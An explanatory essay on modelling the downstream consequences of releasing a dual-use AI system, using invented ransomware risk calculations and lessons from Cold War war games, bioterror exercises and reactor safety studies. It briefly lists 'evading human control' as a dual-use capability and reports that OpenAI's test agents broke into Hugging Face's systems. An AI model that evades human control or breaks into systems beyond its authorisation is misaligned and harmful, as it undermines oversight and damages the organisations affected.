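# Modelling the long-run consequences of a dual-use AI system before it is released

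## What a consequence model is and what decision it serves

A consequence model is an explicit account of the steps that lead from a starting event to its effects, with or without probabilities. Engineers have used such models for reactor accidents, and governments for wars and epidemics. For an AI system, the starting event is usually its release. The model traces what people could do with the system and the harms and benefits that would result, so that the developer can decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

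Developers mostly base release decisions on capability evaluations rather than consequence models. These evaluations test what a system can do, such as break into a practice computer network or correct a laboratory procedure. If the system breaks into the practice network, the developer still doesn't know how many more companies criminals would rob once they had it. A failed test doesn't show that release would be harmless either, because a criminal group may already have the one skill the system lacks.

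Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat test scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score doesn't show who would attack, whom they would target or how. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, and that an AI system makes only some of them easier. The others may need physical equipment, a means of distribution, or materials that governments already control.

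*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno's guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the problem as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what the actor has, such as money, expertise, materials and access, and an AI system adds a few more. A state with a civilian nuclear industry might need only those extra rungs to reach the gate, while a novice could use the same system to read about uranium enrichment but would still lack centrifuges.

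### Terms

A dual-use system has abilities that serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The definition in the US government's Executive Order 14110, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses, focuses on the harmful ones: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. But people who repair software need much the same skill at finding flaws as people who break into it, so a consequence model that tracks only the attackers will miss some of the effects of release.

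A downstream effect is any change in the world that release causes through the later actions of people or the system itself. A pathway is one sequence of steps from the system's output to such an effect. Touzet and colleagues want a written pathway to give its starting point, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop it and the final harm. This is useful because vague stories about AI and catastrophe tend to leave out the barriers.

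The baseline is the estimated risk if the AI system is not available. Uplift is how much access to the system increases a person's or group's success, and marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the baseline. People disagree about which baseline to use. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. The U.S. AI Safety Institute starts from the tools that attackers can already get, including older AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also allows a comparison between open release and a more restricted release of the same system. If a system only matches one that is already free to download, its marginal risk is near zero compared with today's tools but may be large compared with a world without AI.

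"Long-horizon" can describe a pathway with many steps or an effect that takes many years. One ransomware scenario by Murray and colleagues has enough steps to need twelve separate probabilities, yet their estimates cover a single year. They do not claim that their method works for diffuse effects that take many years, such as a technology slowly changing which jobs exist. Each extra step adds an estimate that could be wrong, and these errors can multiply. Over extra years, laws, defences and rival systems can change until the original probabilities no longer apply. Some releases involve both many steps and many years. Once a developer publishes a system's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, nobody can recall them, so even a short pathway stays open for years.

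### The basic calculation

For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split risk into four quantities, which give this formula:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × harm per success

Each p is the probability that one step succeeds, given that every earlier step succeeded. "Expected" means the average over many imagined years, so next year's outcome may differ from the result.

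Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 criminal groups each make 2 attempts a year to hold an organisation's computer files to ransom. To succeed, they must get into the network (probability 0.5), take control of it (0.4) and lock the files before anyone stops them (0.25), so each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. The groups make 400 attempts a year and succeed in 20, each causing $2m of damage, so the baseline damage is $40m a year.

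A developer now releases an AI system. It saves the groups enough time to make 3 attempts each, and it raises the chance of success at the second step from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of success per attempt becomes 0.075, so 600 attempts give 45 successes and $90m of damage. The marginal risk is $50m a year.

Of the $50m increase, extra attempts alone would add $20m, and so would the better second step alone. The remaining $10m appears only when both happen, because the additional attempts are also more likely to succeed. A developer who tested the two abilities separately and added up the results would miss this $10m. The calculation also holds the number of groups at 200, which favours the developer. If easier attacks drew in another 100 groups, the total would reach $135m. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own cyber models leave out this link between the odds of success and the number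 of people who try.

The same chain can extend to a second domain. If 1 success in 20 closes a hospital, closures rise from 1 a year to 2.25. If closures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year rises from about 63% to 89%. The 1 in 20 figure is a new assumption and needs its own evidence, since AI might also change which organisations the groups choose. To add closures to dollars, a modeller must first put a price on lost care.

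So far only the attackers have used the system. Suppose hospitals and companies also use it to spot intrusions sooner, and the third step becomes harder for the attackers.

| Invented case | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Successes | Annual harm | Marginal risk | Hospital closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 0.05 | 20 | $40m | n/a | 1 |
| AI, attackers only | 600 | 0.075 | 45 | $90m | +$50m | 2.25 |
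| AI, third step falls to 0.15 | 600 | 0.045 | 27 | $54m | +$14m | 1.35 |
| AI, third step falls to 0.10 | 600 | 0.03 | 18 | $36m | −$4m | 0.9 |

Release lowers total harm if the value on the third step is below about 0.11, but this result depends heavily on timing. If defenders need six months to reach 0.10 and attackers need none, the first year brings 31.5 successes and $63m of damage, which is $23m above the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also makes net risk depend on how quickly defences spread relative to the threat.

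There is some evidence that defenders gain. CSIS reports that systems in a US military research competition found 18 previously unknown software flaws and produced 11 patches. It also reports that after OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. But these examples only show abilities. A count of patches is not enough to infer a fall from 0.25 to 0.10, just as a hacking score is not enough to infer a rise in crime.

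### Four tools

An event tree branches from one starting event into possible outcomes, with a probability on each branch. It was a central tool of the 1975 American study of reactor accidents. In the invented baseline, half of all attempts fail at the first step, 30% at the second and 15% at the third, which leaves the 5% that succeed. The tree is easy to check because the outcomes must add up to 100%, and a reader can see which barrier stops the most attempts. An attacker who can try two independent routes, each with a 5% chance, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A fault tree works backwards from a given disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

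A Bayesian network is a graph of variables whose probabilities depend on one another, and analysts can update it with evidence. Suppose half of the 200 groups are skilled and pass the first two steps with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, while the unskilled half pass them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the expected number of successes rises from 20 to 29, because groups that pass one step tend to pass the next. A defender who sees a group get into the computer network should raise the probability that it is skilled from 50% to 80%, and the probability that it takes control from 40% to 58%. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a Bayesian network for real attack scenarios. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide which variables influence which, and data seldom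 settle the matter.

Monte Carlo simulation replaces each single number with a range, draws a value from every range and calculates the result, repeating this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. For quantities such as attempts per year, Murray and colleagues use a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If the invented groups most likely make 2 attempts a year, but could make as few as 1 or as many as 9, the mean is 3 and the baseline rises from $40m to $60m. A lopsided range can thus matter more than the best guess. The method does not correct a bad range, and Murray and colleagues warn that theirs probably understates the total where a few rare events cause most of the damage. They would model those events separately.

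Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgements from specialists. AI risk modellers use it for many of their numbers because there are few records of past harm. Murray and colleagues show experts a test task and ask, in effect, how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if this were the hardest task its AI system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and says how confident they are in the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again, without having to agree. One model can take up to a month of the experts' part-time work.

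The same team checked its baseline figures by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware scenario and sending the full set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The team had raised one best guess from 50% to 85%, and he proposed 60%. The result is encouraging but only slight evidence, because there was one reviewer and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

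### Scenario, forecast and decision rule

A scenario describes only what could happen, such as a group breaking into a system, taking control and locking the files. A forecast adds how likely that is and how much harm would follow. Touzet and colleagues trace this division to Kaplan and Garrick, two risk analysts who in 1981 defined risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. People can test a forecast against events, at least in principle. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not change, something in the model is probably wrong.

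A decision rule sets out what to do about the forecast, and modelling cannot produce one. Murray and colleagues report that in American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators chose that limit. In the invented example, a limit of $100m on total annual harm would permit the release, but a limit of $25m on marginal risk would forbid it unless defenders had already reduced the probability at the third step to about 0.18 or lower. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerable level of risk to policymakers because two people can accept every probability in the model and still disagree about the release.

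AI developers' published rules are mostly based on capability thresholds, levels of tested ability that trigger added safeguards, so they don't use the forecast of consequences. The framework by Tse and colleagues is closer to a rule about risk. It sorts open-weight systems into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. The zone definitions contain no probabilities, so assigning a system to a zone still depends heavily on judgement. Because the framework includes options between full release and no release, a developer following it would run the calculation separately for each way of releasing the system, since vetted customers and anonymous downloaders imply different numbers of actors and attempts.

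A rule also has to specify its baseline. Tse and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose annual harm starts at the same invented $40m and each new system adds 10% to the level its predecessor left. If the developer resets the baseline before each release, eight releases in a row stay within a $25m limit on marginal risk, because none adds as much as $8m, and annual harm reaches about $86m. If the baseline stays at the original $40m, the sixth release exceeds the same limit and is blocked.

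## War games and crisis exercises since the 1950s

The formula for expected harm requires a probability for every step, and in the 1950s there was no record of wars between nuclear powers from which to estimate one. Attempts to calculate the odds of nuclear war mostly came later. At the time, planners put people in a room, gave them roles in an invented crisis and watched what they decided. This is a war game, or a tabletop exercise if the players mostly talk through their decisions. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, ran such political-military games in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of those games, stresses that they were played physically, unlike the computer-based games RAND took up soon afterwards.

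### Kahn's escalation ladder

Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, published the best-known model of a nuclear crisis in *On Escalation* (1965), a ladder of 44 rungs, each more dangerous than the one below. The Harvard Crimson's review (1965) describes the bottom rung as an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top as "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal to cause as much destruction as it can. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds.

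| Group | Rungs | Threshold just below the group |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | none |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Don't rock the boat |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | No nuclear use |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | City targeting |

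"Central" refers to the American and Soviet homelands, so the "central sanctuary" threshold is the point at which one side first attacks the other's own territory. More than half of the rungs lie above the threshold of nuclear use. Kahn thought there were many kinds of nuclear war, and that leaders could stop partway through most of them.

A country doesn't have to climb Kahn's ladder one rung at a time. He compared a crisis to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each offering several options, so a government could choose another option on the same floor or get out on a lower one. He meant the ladder as an aid for studying how crises grow and slow down, and warned readers not to treat it as a rigid template, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes. In its account of Kahn's theory, a side is likely to keep climbing when its existence is threatened, or when backing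 down or staying put looks riskier than the next rung.

This assumes that leaders can compare those risks in the middle of a war. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* recounts that in 1960 Kahn still wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it, and that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then suggested that leaders could manage a confrontation step by step, at least early on. One crisis that ended well is weak evidence for that. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature on escalation, including Kahn's work, for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The ladder is also of little help if the two sides put the same action on different rungs. One side might fire a single weapon as a warning, for example, and the other might take it for the start of general war.

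Kahn called his escalation ladder a scenario generator. Unlike an event tree, it has no probabilities and no rule for which rung comes next. A planner can use it to notice an option that others have overlooked, but not to work out how likely a crisis is to reach rung 44.

### How a political-military game runs

In the 1960s the Joint War Games Agency, a Pentagon office, ran crisis games for American officials and officers. Before play, its staff prepared a fact book and an opening scenario. Each team played one side in the crisis. In each move, the teams discussed the situation and sent their decisions in writing to the umpires, known as the control team. The umpires combined the decisions, judged what would have happened and wrote the scenario for the next move. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, on a game of September 1966, contains all of these parts, along with transcripts of the critiques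 that followed.

The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a short game, with three moves played over five days in July 1965. The players were officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank. Senior officials who had not played then watched a filmed summary and discussed it. Many officials would have known a game only through such a summary, which left out most of the arguments between players.

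The umpires used free adjudication, deciding the result of each move by their own judgement instead of by fixed rules, tables or dice. This let players try things that no designer had foreseen. But if a team bombed a railway and the umpires decided that the enemy's supplies kept moving, that result reflected the umpires' beliefs about bombing, which could be wrong.

### Sigma, 1964

The Joint War Games Agency used this format in April 1964 to test proposed American strategies for an escalating conflict in Vietnam. According to the catalogue entry for the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people each, from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies, played two moves over four days under free adjudication. The organisers sought senior participants. The papers filed with the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964) include an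 invitation to McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and an acceptance.

Historians often cite the Sigma games as an early warning that bombing would not make North Vietnam give way. The United States still began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965, so the games had little visible influence on the decision they were meant to inform. Their apparent foresight is also weaker evidence for war gaming than it seems, because people are more likely to remember games that matched later events.

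### Proud Prophet, 1983

NATO's plan for a Soviet attack on Western Europe had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response. In 1983 the Pentagon played the plan through to the end in a war game called Proud Prophet. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reconstructs the game mainly from participants' accounts, because the Defense Department has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report.

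Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run games at RAND, proposed the exercise and led the control team. Several hundred people took part in 12 days of round-the-clock play. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that the players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved, or that Moscow would find out.

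The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO needed four days to trace. Soviet forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When the front began to collapse, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team did the same. Both sides then used larger weapons, which damaged ports and bridges across Europe, and later launched strategic strikes on military targets, which also hit cities. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger followed the plan to its last stage and ordered a general nuclear attack. The game ended with half a billion dead, although neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war.

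American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but the team playing the Soviets did not accept one. According to Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack. The game's influence was much clearer than Sigma's, perhaps because the men who could change the plans had played it themselves. However, the evidence for this influence comes from participants.

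Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them, so Jones goes too far in taking the result to mean that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. The game showed that the whole plan depended on the untested assumption of a ceasefire, but it couldn't establish what the real Soviet leadership would have done.

### Reluctant players

In other Cold War games, by contrast, senior American officials facing possible nuclear war tended not to launch, according to the declassified records studied in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018). They feared nuclear retaliation, but they also worried about damage to their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better. The last two reasons could restrain a government even against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

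Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that real leaders have almost always made the same choice. The agreement is reassuring but doesn't validate the games, since many theories predict the same outcome. Players may also be more careful than real leaders because colleagues are watching them, or less careful because no real city is at stake. Pauly's approach avoids some of this difficulty because he looks at the reasons players gave as well as how often they launched. Those reasons can be checked against other evidence, such as the records of actual crises.

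### Taiwan, 2022 to 2026

*Confronting Armageddon*, by Mark Cancian and colleagues (2024), reports the results of a nuclear game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Most games are run only once, but CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran this one 15 times, with 85 participants in all. Every run had the same starting point, although the team varied China's nuclear posture and whether American forces had permission to strike the Chinese mainland. Players acted as operational commanders who could recommend nuclear use or a settlement.

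| How the game ended | Games |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire and phased Chinese withdrawal | 5 |
| Ceasefire with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear exchange | 3 |
| Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, earlier status quo restored | 1 |
| No settlement by the end of play | 1 |

In 12 of the games the invasion came close to defeat, and in seven of those the China team used nuclear weapons, typically 12 to 30. The outcomes then varied with the American team's reply. Two American teams withdrew and accepted a Chinese enclave. One attacked China's nuclear forces, which also ended with an enclave. Three struck Chinese cities, or military and economic targets inside them, and all three games ended in global nuclear war. One fired fewer than ten weapons at Chinese forces on Taiwan, and both sides returned to the status quo. In an eighth case, an American team used nuclear weapons first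 because it wrongly believed it was losing, though the umpires had thought its losses unexceptional.

Cancian and colleagues conclude that imminent defeat creates the greatest pressure for nuclear use, and that Washington should prepare face-saving ways out for Beijing before any war. The second conclusion is a good example of a missing option, but the first needs more caution because the game's combat models tended to give China early success followed by setbacks. Most China teams were therefore bound to face defeat eventually, and other possible causes of nuclear use had fewer chances to appear.

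The players' role probably also explains part of the contrast with Pauly's reluctant officials. Operational commanders think about saving a campaign, whereas a president also has to think about voters, allies and a place in history. The designers played down political factors to study the military logic of nuclear use. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Matthew Cancian (2025) acknowledges that political leaders might hold back where these players didn't.

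He nevertheless uses the games to argue against a larger American arsenal. He writes that China teams went ahead whether they expected retaliation from 300 warheads or 1,000, and that no American team felt short of tactical nuclear weapons. But arsenal size was not one of the two conditions varied between runs, so his argument depends on how players explained their choices, not on a comparison between games with small and large arsenals.

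A different design produced nearly the opposite advice. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that has called for a larger nuclear force, published *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*. The exercise's designers scripted nuclear escalation three weeks into a war set in 2030. Heritage concluded that the two sides could keep a nuclear war below the level of a large strategic exchange, and that the United States would run acutely short of non-strategic nuclear weapons. Because the designers scripted the escalation, the exercise can't show that players would have started it. The finding that escalation could be contained comes from a single exercise, while three of the eight games with wartime nuclear use in the CSIS series ended in catastrophe.

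Leaving something out of a game also affects how it is played. CSIS had earlier run its Taiwan game 24 times without nuclear weapons. Becca Wasser, who took part and runs a gaming laboratory at another think tank, told Insinna and Katz (2022), in *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’*, that excluding them made sense because it kept the game manageable. The exclusion also meant that players did not have to consider whether a conventional attack might provoke a nuclear one.

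### Dark Winter and the argument about smallpox

Biological exercises used the same format and added an epidemic model, so an observer can trace the effect of a single number in the model. The most influential, Dark Winter, took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, in three meetings that covered two weeks of a smallpox attack. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* gives the organisers' account.

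Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, sets out the assumptions, which the players never saw. Attackers released the virus in shopping malls in three cities and infected 3,000 people. Each of those people infected ten more, 30% of the infected died, and the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine.

At the first meeting, with 50 known or suspected cases, the players had to decide whom to vaccinate, what to tell the public and whether to respond militarily. They chose ring vaccination, in which health workers isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them, and they told the public at once. They also sent another aircraft carrier group to the Persian Gulf, because there were hints in the briefings that Iraq was responsible. By day six there were 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, and schools had closed nationwide. The players left decisions about isolation and the National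 Guard to the states. By day 13 there were 16,000 cases and at least 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. The organisers projected 30,000 second-generation infections and 10,000 deaths, with a tenfold rise in every generation after that.

Scientific American reported that many scientists found this too extreme, especially the assumption that each patient would infect ten others for several generations. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, supports them. It found that the first cases infected a median of 2 people, with a range from 0 to 38, often before anyone had recognised the disease.

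The calculation below shows how much the transmission rate matters over four generations of the epidemic. It changes only that rate and keeps Dark Winter's 3,000 first infections and 30% death rate.

| People infected by each case | Total infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,333,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 120,000 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 45,000 | 13,500 |
| 3 at first, then 0.25 | about 14,800 | about 4,400 |

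The top row matches Scientific American's totals for the scenario of three million infected and one million dead. Lowering the value from 10 to 2 cuts deaths by a factor of 74, because the error compounds with each generation.

The designers based their choice of 10 on 34 outbreaks that travellers had brought into Europe between 1958 and 1973, allowing for some remaining immunity. The Center for Health Security also argues that smallpox has never broken out in a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. Barrett counters with an outbreak among unvaccinated people in south-eastern Nigeria, where the virus spread only modestly and mostly between close contacts. A traveller who set off 174 infections in Yugoslavia in 1972 still infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household.

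The median of 2 is also the wrong replacement, because with 3,000 first cases the average matters, and it is probably higher since a few outbreaks spread very widely. Weiss, Weiss and colleagues add in *Rethinking Smallpox* (2004) that attackers might use an aerosol or an engineered virus. An aerosol would mainly raise the number of first infections, but engineering the virus might change how it spreads from person to person, in which case past outbreaks would be a poor guide.

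Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox game played in January 2005, moved closer to the critics' position. It used the rates in the last row of the table, according to a list of its assumptions from the Center for Health Security (2022). One of its organisers says in Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* that they tried to choose estimates that a wide range of public health officials would accept, because the problem was serious enough even with conservative estimates.

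Dark Winter's warning of a vaccine shortage doesn't depend on the high transmission rate. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a 2001 paper, found that health workers in 14 past outbreaks had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. At that ratio, 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. Even if each person infected only two others, Dark Winter's first two generations would total 9,000 cases and require about 19 million doses. The ratio ranged from 9 to more than 100,000 across outbreaks, so a shortage is likely rather than certain, but it is much better supported than the figure of a million deaths.

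Participants briefed Congress and the vice-president on their conclusions, and Barrett credits these briefings with winning support for a national smallpox vaccination campaign. He also objects that the players' own briefings left out epidemics that health workers had contained quickly, and the poor clinics and roads that had helped the disease spread among Kosovo's Albanians in 1972. The hint about Iraq, which later proved false, brought a political agenda into an exercise meant to test public health.

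In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security used a similar format for Clade X, in which players advised a US president after terrorists released an engineered respiratory virus. Critics of Dark Winter could compare its transmission rate with decades of smallpox records, but an invented virus has no such records, so the death toll in this kind of exercise depends even more on the designers' assumptions.

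### What a game can add to a consequence model

Games are good at revealing steps that an analyst working alone would leave out. Proud Prophet's official report notes that signals which seemed simple and clear to one side were hard for the other to understand. In the CSIS series, two American teams were so shocked by their early losses that they thought they were heading for defeat, so one accepted a bad settlement. Few analysts would include the possibility that a commander misjudges a war that is going roughly to plan. A developer could use a game before releasing an AI system, with security staff playing a criminal group and hospital managers trying to keep their wards open. If the managers find that they need a supplier whose own network is down, the developer has to include that supplier in the model.

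Cancian and colleagues state that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from their results, and the small number of games is enough to justify that warning. Three of the 15 games, or 20%, included a nuclear exchange. If the games were independent and each had the same chance of a nuclear exchange, that result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance from about 4% to 48%. A pathway that occurs in 1 crisis out of 100 would be absent from 86% of 15-game series.

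More games would narrow the range, and language models can now play thousands of them, but the games would still not be a random sample of future crises. The designers choose where the crisis begins, how combat works and which questions the players face. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's final script for the *Dark Winter* exercise includes a memo advising the president which issues the first meeting should settle. The choice of players matters too. Members of the American intelligence community played China in the CSIS series, and they may share mistaken beliefs about Beijing that repeating the games would not reveal.

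These limits affect practical advice. American strikes on the Chinese mainland never provoked a nuclear response in the CSIS games, and Cancian and colleagues recommend that US war plans accept more risk there. But even if all 15 games had included such strikes, and each had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear response, about one in five such series would have had none. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) held only two Taiwan exercises, and in one of them the China team answered attacks on the mainland with a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam.

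## Accident trees for reactors and for nuclear war, from 1975

War games could not supply the probability of a nuclear war. Reactor engineers had a similar problem with meltdowns, because no commercial water-cooled reactor had ever melted down. They broke the accident into smaller failures that they had records for, such as a pump that doesn't start. If they got these failures right and combined them correctly, they could calculate the probability of an accident nobody had seen. Analysts later tried the same method on nuclear war, but there are no records for the most important of the smaller events.

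### From barriers to probabilities

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the worst damage a reactor accident could do, to help Congress write a law on who would pay for it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the estimate was 3,400 deaths and $7bn of property damage if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor ran. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

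Regulators could manage without that figure as long as they could argue that the barriers would hold. They required designers to show that a plant could withstand a fixed list of accidents, with the containment building as the last barrier. This argument weakened in the 1960s as reactors grew larger. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after shutdown, and in a large reactor that heat can melt the core, which can then breach the containment. Public safety therefore depended on the cooling systems that prevent a meltdown, so regulators had to ask how often those systems would fail.

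In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4m. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some AEC officials wanted to use the calculations to prove that reactors were safe. There was also doubt about whether the method would work, because earlier reliability calculations had often given failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience.

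### How WASH-1400 worked

Rasmussen's team considered two kinds of starting event. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve breaks and the cooling water escapes. In a transient, something else, such as a loss of outside electricity, forces the reactor to shut down, and the plant still has to remove the decay heat. For each starting event, the engineers drew an event tree with a branch point for each safety system. They calculated the probabilities with fault trees, using data on component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors. This let them estimate how often emergency cooling would fail even though they had no record of whole systems failing.

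Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one. Each fails to start 2% of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. But a fire in the cables could disable both at once. If this happens in 1 emergency out of 1,000, the chance of losing both pumps rises to about 0.14%. The rest of the sequence might look like this:

| Step (invented figures) | Chance of this step | Running total per reactor-year |
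|---|---|---|
| A small pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both pumps fail and the core melts | 0.14% | 1 in 710,000 |
| The containment fails early | 10% | 1 in 7.1 million |
| The wind blows towards a town | 20% | 1 in 36 million |

An analyst who left out the fire would make every total after the first line 3.5 times too low. When one event disables several safety systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through control cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling. The core didn't melt, but safety systems that looked separate on paper had failed together.

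In the last steps, the team used the size of each possible release, weather records and census data to calculate health effects for 140,000 combinations. They allowed for evacuation, based on how people had left other disasters. Their main results follow. Early deaths are those within about a year.

| Outcome | Chance per reactor-year | Share of core melts | Chance per year, 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
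| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | all | 1 in 200 |
| Relocation from 20 square miles | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1 million |

On these figures, 100 reactors running for 30 years have a 14% chance of at least one meltdown, so the team did not expect meltdowns to be especially rare. The results were reassuring because of the later steps, where the team estimated that most meltdowns would hurt nobody because containment, weather and evacuation would limit the harm.

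According to the executive summary's famous comparison, based on these figures, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteor to kill 1,000 people in a given year. But the comparison included only early deaths. In WASH-1400's own tables, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total of thousands of cases. The team disclosed this restriction and explained that there was no comparable long-term data for other kinds of disaster, but a reader who looked only at the graphs would have missed most of the harm.

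### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Critics attacked this so strongly that in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978 that the uncertainties were "in general, greatly understated" (quoted in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia). It couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it thought event trees and fault trees were sound and wanted regulators to use them more.

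In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it did not reject the method. This distinction was sensible, because a fault tree can show that two pumps share a cable even if nobody knows how often cables burn.

On 28 March 1979, a little over two months later, the main water pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the escaping water, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

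Rasmussen's team had foreseen much of this. They had attributed much of the risk to transients, small leaks and human error, when licensing rules concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. They had also predicted that the most likely core melt would kill nobody and do less than $1m of damage outside the plant. But their fault trees mostly covered people who forgot a step or left equipment in the wrong state, and had no branch for a crew that deliberately turned down working pumps because it misunderstood the accident. That crew resembled the commanders in the CSIS Taiwan games who thought they were losing a war that was going roughly to plan. The team had also chosen not to count damage to the plant itself, so their results left out the largest cost, about $1bn to clean up the wrecked reactor.

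The accident happened earlier than the study's estimates would suggest. American plants had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years, so the chance of a core melt by then was about 2% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 11% at 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's range. One accident doesn't refute either figure, but it supports Lewis's view that the range was too narrow.

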